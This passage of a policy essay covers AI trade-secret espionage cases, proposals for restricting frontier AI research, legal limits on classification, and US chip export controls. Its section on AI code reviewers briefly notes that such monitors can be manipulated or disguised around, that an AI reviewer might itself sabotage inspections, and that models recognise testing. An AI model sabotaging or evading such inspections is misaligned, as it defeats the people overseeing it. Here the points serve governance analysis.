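Theft is the most obvious kind of leak, and Soviet spies showed how much of a secret project it could expose. In the clearest recent AI case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on 29 January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Ding took more than 2,000 pages containing Google's trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. During that time, he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

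In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He left the trade-secret convictions in place. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, MLex reports in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

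The stolen pages described how to build and run the hardware, not a training method such as o1's. They would help a company get more out of its chips or design new ones, but it would still need engineers and a manufacturer. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and his company claimed in a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's system. This was a sales pitch, and A. Q. Khan's experience with stolen centrifuge drawings suggests that it was optimistic. The defence said there was no evidence that anyone had used the material commercially.

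The defence also argued that many Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026). The jury did not accept this as an excuse, but companies find such secrets hard to protect because the engineers who run a data centre need to know how it works. Ding was still able to copy the files to his own computer in December 2023, more than a year and a half after he began taking them. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A professional intelligence service might therefore have done better.

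The second case has not yet come to trial. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in a conference room where staff discussed confidential research, product plans and business development. They charged him with illegally intercepting conversations, not with stealing trade secrets. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

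Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer denies any foreign involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026). In a November court filing described in Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, prosecutors said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government and that many of his recordings involved "what may be trade secrets". The article also reports that he denied stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

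At a hearing on 24 November, prosecutors said investigators had recovered 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and found trade-secret material on his computer. But the week before, they had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge released him on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

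So far the public evidence does not show that a rival learned anything from the recordings. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has already cited the case as evidence of "the lengths that people will go to" to overtake the United States, though Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored.

The alleged target is still of interest because people in meetings discuss which approaches work and what the company will try next, even though nobody can record a model's weights there. Amy Kremer, who chairs a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI, told Fox News Digital that "you don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information", as Mint reports. R1 supports her point, because a short public account of what had worked was enough to help several companies catch up. A spy could pass on the same kind of information before any announcement, and so remove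 the lead a company has built up by then, which release dates do not show.

### Know-how that rivals lack

Some evidence, including some from R1 itself, suggests that AI secrecy is less hopeless than R1 makes it look. In March 2025 a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported trying DeepSeek's method. A straightforward version of GRPO brought an open 32-billion-parameter model to about 30% on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same model. The team complained that DeepSeek and OpenAI had concealed key details of their training.

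DeepSeek had published its algorithm, its rewards and many of its settings, but competent researchers still fell 17 points short of its result, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge would predict. The team then found several improvements, reached 50% with half as many training steps and published its code. The missing know-how had protected DeepSeek's lead on this model for only about two months. That protection might have lasted longer if nobody had published the basic method, or if each experiment had required a much larger model.

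Some of this know-how consists of minor details that are expensive to discover. DeepSeek found, for example, that limiting the size of each change in training too tightly made the model perform worse, while limiting it too loosely could make training unstable. It also found that the final stage of training went wrong if rewards from other models continued for too long, so it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. A rival without the paper might have needed several failed runs to learn each of these facts.

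Large-scale engineering may be harder to copy than an algorithm. To make millions of long attempts, a company has to keep many chips working at once and recover when some fail. DeepSeek already had a strong base model and the software to train it when OpenAI announced o1. A company without them would have taken longer, even with access to R1's paper. Google's secrets in the Ding case largely concerned this kind of engineering, which suggests that Google considered it worth protecting.

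A leader can also stay ahead by continuing to improve, as OpenAI did with o3. Ridenour called this security by achievement. It works for a company that wants to be first, because the company needs to hide each method only until it has a better one. It is much less useful for keeping a dangerous ability from spreading, since a rival that is always a few months behind still gets it.

### What better security could protect

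Companies could guard their secrets better than they do. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have defined five levels of security for AI models. The first is enough to stop amateur hackers, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable intelligence services, which can assign a thousand or more people to an operation lasting years. According to AI Frontiers, the fifth level might require measures such as isolated data centres, checks on the origin of every component and continuous monitoring of staff.

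Vetting would be slow, since a standard American background check can take months or even years. Investigators might also be unable to clear many of the people a project most wanted, because by one estimate nearly half of the world's leading AI researchers come originally from China. Strict rules could also drive people away. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work at a startup instead. The physicists at Los Alamos accepted such conditions during a world war, when few other employers were competing for them.

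Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, thinks the burden would be smaller than this implies, because most people in an AI company do not need direct access to the full weights of its best model. Only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules. This is a good answer for weights, because a company can lock away the file that holds them. However, Nevo adds that there is currently no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be certain that nobody can extract sensitive information from it.

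Restricting access protects methods less well than it protects weights. An engineer can improve a training method without copying the weights, but has to know what the method is. Oppenheimer used much the same argument to win approval for his colloquium at Los Alamos. An AI company could restrict technical discussions more severely than Los Alamos did, but this would slow its progress, and its researchers could still take their knowledge of the method to a competitor.

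## Attempts to define which AI research to restrict, 2025–2026

A government that wants to restrict dangerous research has to define which research it means, whereas a company can keep a training method secret simply because rivals would want it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and American officials proposed several definitions, based on a project's topic, its likely uses, the compute behind a model or the model's performance in tests.

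### A paper that a reviewer could not classify

In February 2024 DeepSeek published the paper that introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper described a model of 7 billion parameters that solved school and competition mathematics problems. GRPO used less memory than an older algorithm because it did not need a second neural network to estimate how well each attempt was going. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. A government reviewer asked before publication whether the paper was dangerous could reasonably have taken it for a more efficient way to make a maths tutor. Less than a year later, DeepSeek had used the same algorithm to train R1, a model in the same class as o1.

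GRPO's formula needs only a numerical score for each attempt, so it changes a model's weights by the same rule whether a developer rewards correct sums or breaking into computers. The danger comes from the problems and rewards, which a developer would choose after reading the paper.

The reviewer would also have had to guess how the method would work on a much larger model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites reports from industry that many ideas do well in small experiments but poorly in large ones. He adds that the field has no strong basis for predicting a model's abilities from what goes into making it.

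Even a finished model may be dangerous only in some settings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, without a fixed threshold for parameters or compute. It says the boundary moves as technology improves and as people give models different tools and permissions. A model that can only answer questions is less worrying than the same model with the passwords to a power station, but a paper about its training method would not show which kind of access it has.

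A strict reviewer might have blocked the GRPO paper anyway, because it improved a general training method. But the same standard would block a large share of AI papers, since most of them claim that some method works better than an earlier one.

### Topics and tiers

The most ambitious proposal defines restricted research by topic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. The treaty would control chips and also restrict research, because developers who cannot get more chips can still make progress with better algorithms and data.

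Under the draft, some restricted research is banned and the rest is controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. According to Scher's later paper, the restrictions focus on work likely to advance the most capable models, such as research on general-purpose abilities and potentially AI chip design. They might also cover work that would undermine the treaty's inspections, such as methods for training a model on many scattered computers. The drafters want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, so that people can still build safe and useful models for particular tasks.

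A reviewer applying these categories would look at what a paper tries to improve. Methods for training on scattered computers are fairly easy to recognise, because an author can hardly describe one without saying what it does. The boundary between general and narrow AI is much less clear. GRPO appeared in a paper about a narrow mathematical model and proved useful for training general ones. Reviewers who trusted a paper's stated subject would miss cases like this, but disregarding it would lead them to restrict much of the research on narrow models that the drafters want to protect.

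Safety research is similarly hard to classify. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on human judgements of its behaviour, partly because they wanted AI to do what people intended. The technique later became one of the main ways of turning language models into useful commercial chatbots. A reviewer in 2017 could correctly have classified the work as either safety research or capability research.

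Reviewers can put doubtful cases in the controlled category instead of banning them. This is sensible, but if most cases are doubtful, governments will end up monitoring most of the field.

*Restricting Dangerous Research* also recommends a treaty, and considers sorting research into three tiers by how much peaceful use it has, an idea taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules of controlled chemicals. The first tier would cover research with minimal beneficial applications, such as automated cyberattack weapons. The second would cover technology with substantial good and bad uses, such as AI agents that use tools. The third would cover technology that is mainly commercial but that people could misuse, such as personalised advertising. The paper calls this system imperfect because almost all AI research has both good and bad uses.

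Another weakness of the chemical comparison is that a laboratory can identify a chemical from a sample, whatever its owner says it is for, but an inspector cannot take a sample of research on AI agents. Even the chemical schedules have had gaps. They did not list the Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and member states added them only in 2019. The convention had always prohibited their use as weapons, however, because it bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, whether or not the schedules list it.

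*Restricting Dangerous Research* favours classifying research by level of risk, so as to rely less on intent. Rules would be stricter for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, than for recommendation systems. The paper does not say how to classify the many projects that fall between these two examples. A better coding assistant, for instance, contributes to recursive self-improvement if engineers at an AI company use it to write training software. Reviewers who looked only for papers about self-improvement would miss the assistant, but if they counted everything that helps AI engineers, they would include ordinary programming tools too.

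American legislators face the same problem. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Auditors would need some way to measure recursive self-improvement, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposed federal framework, says that no agreed way of evaluating it exists. The critique says the same about loss of control over AI, and even about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

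### Compute and hazard levels

Using a numerical threshold can avoid most of these arguments. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on AI exports that controlled chips and required a licence to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models less powerful than the best open one. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

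A reviewer applying such a rule does not have to understand the model at all. A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold, and the reinforcement learning that followed added little. The rule would have exempted R1 anyway because its weights were open, but a closed model made in the same way would also have been far below the threshold. Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If better methods halve the necessary compute every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. The threshold would also cover mediocre models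 that were trained inefficiently.

The rule applied to trained models, so it would not have stopped anyone from publishing a training method. It was easy to apply partly because it did not cover training methods, which are the hardest to judge.

A crude threshold does less harm if crossing it only brings extra scrutiny, because a developer covered by mistake just has some paperwork to do. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure of 10²⁶ to trigger such scrutiny. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary on the bill, anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in recent AI spending must also publish a safety framework and undergo annual independent audits.

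*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, would replace the single number with a scale of hazard levels. The document is unsigned and has no named issuing office or organisation. The government's standards institute, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish the scale and the safeguards required at each level within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities.

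The proposal bases its scale on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Officials categorise a nuclear facility by starting with the amount of each radioactive material inside and comparing it with published quantities. They know fairly well how much harm a given amount of plutonium can do. Examiners at an AI company would instead have to rely largely on tests of the model. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed evaluations of this kind, and six months is very little time to develop them.

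The examiners would miss any dangerous ability that their tests failed to bring out. They might also rate a model as hazardous because it knows a lot of biology, although, according to the proposal, such models could help cure deadly diseases. Their main advantage over someone who reads manuscripts is that they could see a company's plans and review its safeguards during development. They could therefore find out how the company meant to use a method such as GRPO, which they could not learn from the paper alone.

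The proposals would have treated the GRPO paper quite differently in February 2024.

| Proposal | What a reviewer examines | Likely decision on the GRPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Whether the work advances general AI | Monitored or banned, if the reviewer saw that the method was general |
| Tiers by peaceful use | What people would use it for | Lowest or middle tier |
| Levels of risk | How much harm it could lead to | Unclear |
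| Export rule of 2025 | Training compute of a model's weights | Not covered |
| Hazard levels | Test results of a model | Not covered until someone trained a dangerous model with it |

### Checking compliance before settling the boundary

By design, Scher's 2026 paper leaves open which research a treaty should restrict. It catalogues 28 mechanisms governments could use to check that nobody was doing banned research, wherever they drew the line. Eight concern secret projects, and twelve concern organisations that declare themselves to inspectors, such as today's AI companies. Five would check what known chips are being used for, and three would keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

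Some of these mechanisms rely on people who know more than a document reveals, such as whistleblowers who know what their project is for. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, run sting operations or search laboratories.

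Another mechanism is to test whether models are improving. If a treaty restricts both compute and research, models should stop improving, so an unexplained improvement suggests that someone has broken the rules. But inspectors can test only models they can access, and some models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Scher concludes that the results could only indicate a need to investigate further.

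Governments still need to draw a clear boundary, because a whistleblower has to know that the work is forbidden. An engineer might make the software for a permitted model run faster and realise that the same change would speed up the training of a banned one. If she cannot tell whether she has broken the rules, her colleagues will not know whether to report her. Scher wants inspectors to explain the rules to researchers, but governments have to write them first.

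Governments could instead focus on researchers, because few people have the skills to advance the most capable models. Scher thinks the relevant researchers plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands. The leading AI companies have thousands of technical staff, but a count that included all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies would reach tens of millions. Tens of thousands is far more than the few dozen cryptographers whose papers the NSA reviewed around 1980. But half a million Americans had clearance for nuclear weapons information in 1966, so monitoring tens of thousands of people is at least administratively possible.

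Scher also expects a legal ban to discourage most of them. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but warns that this is speculative. If 30,000 people now do such work, the remaining effort would equal that of 300 to 3,000 people. A few dozen civilian cryptographers were enough to match GCHQ, but they needed little equipment, whereas researchers working illegally on AI would have to hide their experiments as well as their ideas.

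Counting people will become less useful as AI systems take over the research. Anyone can copy such a system, and Scher thinks it would be much harder to find than a human expert, especially if it ran on consumer hardware. He sees one advantage, since intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI could make it cheaper to look for restricted research. Scher describes a system that would read all the code at a high-risk organisation, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents too. It would report only possible violations to inspectors, so the organisation could keep its trade secrets. Programmers already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, and some of these could be adapted.

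Suppose an AI company's engineers make 10,000 changes to its code each week, and 10 of these involve restricted research. An AI reviewer that flags 99% of the restricted changes and 1% of the others would flag about 110, of which only about 10 would be violations. Human inspectors could not read all 10,000 changes, but they could read the 110 flagged ones carefully.

These rates assume that nobody is trying to deceive the reviewer. Scher points out that someone might manipulate the AI into approving forbidden code, or that the AI might itself sabotage the inspections. The AI would also have to be good enough at reviewing code, and outside inspectors would have to confirm that the right review took place every time, which is difficult if the company runs the computers. An engineer who found a way to disguise one change could use it again, and the reviewer's success rate against her might fall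 from 99% to almost nothing. If every company used the same reviewer, the disguise might work at all of them.

An AI reviewer would also struggle with the GRPO paper, because the important information was how other developers would later use the method, and the manuscript did not contain it. Making review cheaper would not help. Scher sees a related problem with requiring researchers to register their plans in advance, since the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. The NSA had this difficulty when it approved Rivest's grant. Registration could still make it harder for violators to plead ignorance, because either the authorities had cleared the restricted research by mistake or the researcher had evaded the system.

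A computer may be better at recognising whether a method is new than whether it is dangerous. Scher's example of a useful finding is that a piece of code "implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". The reviewer reaches this finding by comparing the code with a list of known methods, without having to predict its consequences. The draft treaty similarly treats the use of novel AI methods as evidence that restricted research has taken place. Inspectors who checked every training run on large, known clusters could catch a secret project that invented a method on a few hidden chips and then needed a bigger computer to exploit it, but not one that also did its training in secret.

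This test resembles the born-secret rule, under which nuclear data remains secret until officials decide to release it. It would have covered the GRPO paper, along with nearly every harmless innovation in AI. Scher would exempt new methods that are irrelevant to frontier AI, but somebody would then have to judge relevance, which brings back much of the original problem. Many false alarms are tolerable under a treaty that aims to halt progress, but they would be much harder to justify under a law aimed at a few dangerous projects.

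Scher also considers limits on a model's training data that a computer could measure. For example, a treaty might allow no more than 5% of the data to be computer code, so that the model could not do AI research. But a percentage does not limit the absolute amount: 5% of a 15-trillion-token dataset is 750 billion tokens of code. Scher would therefore also require the finished model to score below some level on tests of AI research, though he notes that nobody can currently prove an upper limit on what a model can do.

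### Could American law classify AI research?

American officials generally cannot classify private research unless it concerns nuclear data. Zhang and Henderson argue that the born-secret provisions may apply to AI, and may override state laws on the risks of nuclear and radiological information. If those provisions do apply, they might cover a model that can explain how to design a nuclear bomb, but they would not cover a general training method. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law before the government could classify work like the GRPO paper.

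Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights. This distinction is plausible because researchers explain algorithms to one another in papers and code, but don't read weights to learn what their author thinks. The *Junger* ruling protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

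Supporters of a new law would have some arguments. The presumption against prior restraints is not absolute, and the judge in the *Progressive* case gave weight to Congress having passed a specific law on nuclear data. Congress could pass a similar law for AI. *Junger* also left room for narrow restrictions on code for national security. And if publication might lead to a catastrophe, a court might again accept the argument from disparity of risk.

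The objections are stronger, at least for published research. In the Pentagon Papers case, two justices wanted proof that publication would surely cause direct and immediate harm. A paper like DeepSeek's could hurt someone only after another developer adopted the method, chose a dangerous use, trained a model and released or misused it. The government would find it very hard to show that such harm was certain or would happen soon.

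The difficulty of recognising which research is restricted also creates a legal problem. A criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts can strike it down if it is too vague. Publishers in 1979 could at least tell that an article on the hydrogen bomb concerned nuclear weapons, but a researcher subject to a ban on "advancing frontier AI capabilities" might not know whether her own paper was illegal. Congress could make the rule clearer by forbidding the publication of every new training method, but that would restrict far more speech than necessary.

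A treaty would not overcome these objections, because American courts do not allow treaties to override the Constitution. *Restricting Dangerous Research* also predicts, based on *Bernstein*, that courts would reject a ban on publishing algorithmic advances. This is probably right, but *Bernstein* is weak support because the appeals court withdrew its opinion. *Junger* and the Pentagon Papers case are better authorities.

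Congress would have a stronger case if it regulated what people do instead of what they publish, for example by requiring a licence for large training runs. It could also try to control the transfer of weights, although Mark and Scher consider a restriction on open release to be a prior restraint too, imposed administratively. Training runs and weights are also easier for officials to recognise than dangerous ideas. The law thus gives the government more freedom to restrict things that are easy to identify than to restrict manuscripts, which a reviewer would have to judge.

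### The White House's unpublished criteria

The American government has meanwhile set up a system for reviewing finished models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it told agencies to develop a framework through which companies could voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order says the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* instead reports that the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

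Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the framework met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirms that the government finalised the text in August without publishing it. Semafor reports that the framework concerns cybersecurity risks and that the White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the best models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones.

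The White House later shared general details with a few technology companies, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Advocacy groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to demand the parameters of the review. Another group, Protect Democracy, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell how officials decide which models to review, which tests they run or what result would worry them.

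Some secrecy about a review is reasonable. Companies that know the exact tests can train their models to pass them, and a detailed list of the abilities officials fear might help an attacker. The NSA had a similar reason for refusing to tell Hellman which topics to avoid. But the government could announce which abilities it tests for and which models it covers without publishing the tests themselves. Semafor's columnist points out that nobody approves medicines by a secret method. The columnist suspects that reliable methods for testing models do not yet exist, so the government has little to hide, and thinks the review's real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do.

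Reviewing a model for cybersecurity risks is easier than recognising dangerous research in general, because testers can give the model a simulated network to attack and see how far it gets. But by then the developer has already invented the method and trained the model, so the review can delay a release but does not keep the research secret.

A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make reviews compulsory and define their purpose in law. The NSA would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the company would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The bill would also require developers to tell the NSA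 how they trained their models, so its reviewers would see methods that companies now keep from one another.

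## AI chips as a physical bottleneck, 2022–2026

Because reviewers struggle to recognise dangerous AI research, governments have concentrated on the hardware that developers need. Officials can count chips without understanding what anyone does with them. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and these controls are the best test so far of whether chips can be a physical bottleneck for AI, as fissile material was for nuclear weapons.

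### Why chips look controllable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or skilled staff. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide. A supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and may occupy a building the size of several football fields. Whoever holds chips can also stop others from using them, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed.

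Very few companies can make the best chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, tries to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

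General Groves's purchases of uranium did not preserve the American nuclear monopoly for long, because other countries could open new mines. A country without access to ASML's machines would find them harder to replace, because they took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In this respect chips may be a stronger bottleneck than uranium was, although a share of current production is weak evidence of what a determined government can build in ten years.

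### Differences from fissile material

Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than the fissile material it is usually compared to, because it processes something else. They liken a data centre to an enrichment plant. The equivalent of enriched uranium would then be the trained model, but a company can copy its model's weights as often as it likes and still keep them, which is impossible with uranium.

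Sastry and colleagues consider this one of the significant limits of the comparison. Citing Kemp's work on centrifuges, they argue that information about bomb design has often not been enough for a country to get the bomb, whereas published weights would let one person with moderate machine learning skills use a model without training it. This is already possible with open-weight models, which have recently trailed the best models by only months.

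AI chips are also hard to monitor because they have many civilian uses. Weapons-grade uranium has few uses outside bombs, naval reactors and some research reactors, so a government that finds an undeclared stock has good reason to worry. Companies buy AI chips for chatbots, advertising, drug research and thousands of other purposes, so a large data centre is not suspicious in itself, and an inspector cannot tell from outside what its chips are computing. Finding out would require the owner to monitor customers' work and report on it, which raises privacy concerns.

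Developers can also rent chips by the hour from cloud companies, which often know little about what their customers do with them. A power company can similarly pay a foreign plant to enrich its uranium, but the plant can measure how far it has enriched the uranium before handing it over.

Chip controls can let more through than nuclear controls and still work. A thief with 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium might have enough for a bomb, so nuclear controls have to be almost perfect. Training a leading AI model takes so many chips that a rival could get thousands despite export controls and still be well short of what it needs.

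### American controls and the H200

The first American rules barred Chinese buyers from chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with one another. Nvidia then designed versions with slower connections, such as the H800, to sell in China, and the government barred those too in October 2023.

President Trump partly reversed the policy in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such exports case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to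 test the chips, which incurred a 25% tariff when imported for testing.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips. Three of them, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, received permission to buy more than 400,000 chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

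By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. It wanted its technology companies to buy domestic chips, and it let H200s into the mainland only under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries came in August. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters, reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each by November, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission.

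The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If all 600,000 chips were part of those sales, they would have cost $4,000 each, but an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales elsewhere or at another time, or the estimate is too high.

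On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why. The American government had never approved sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and the H200 was already two generations behind Nvidia's latest. That week Trump suggested China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports.

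For part of 2026, China refused advanced chips that the United States would have let it buy, in order to encourage its own chipmakers. No country seeking a bomb in the 1940s refused uranium for a similar reason. China's refusal makes it difficult to judge the American controls by how many advanced chips it had in 2026.

### Closing the rental market

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent computing power abroad on chips it was not allowed to buy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

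A new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports.

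The rule applies even if a data centre installed its chips years ago and only later found a Chinese customer. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), exporters also need a licence if someone will use the remote access to train or supply models for the restricted companies. The rule exempts computing that serves only commercial recommendation systems. Exporters now also need licences for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS thinks are more likely than other countries to let chips reach China.

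The same rule formally abolished the January 2025 export framework, including its control on model weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The government had never enforced that framework. The United States thus tightened its controls on the machines that produce models but dropped its control on the weights, which are far easier to move than the machines.

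China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It is too early to know how well the rule works. Much depends on whether data centres can find out who ultimately owns their customers, and the American government's own checks have sometimes looked unreliable. The Commerce Department cleared New Matrix, a Chinese company, to buy H200s, but *New York Times* reporters found no sign of activity at its listed address, according to Cybernews.

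### Smuggled chips, Chinese chips and DeepSeek

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range covers everything from a minor nuisance to a serious failure of the controls. Even an exact total would not be enough to judge how strong China's best developers were, because 140,000 chips scattered among hundreds of owners cannot train one model efficiently.

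China's output is also uncertain. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia sells millions a year. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they have to make advanced chips with older equipment, more slowly and with more waste. James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market. Beijing has restricted foreign competition, which makes this weaker evidence of success, but guaranteed sales also give Chinese companies money and a reason to improve. Sastry and colleagues had warned that export controls encourage a rival to build its own supply chain.

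DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known model from a Chinese company under the export controls. DeepSeek said that it trained R1's base model, V3, on 2,048 H800s, which were legal to export to China until October 2023. R1 therefore shows that skilled engineers could do a lot with the chips the first rules allowed, but it is not by itself evidence that the controls were evaded.

R1 doesn't show that chips had stopped mattering. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Both DeepSeek and American officials had reasons to favour this claim, but it fits the company's published engineering, much of which was about saving compute.
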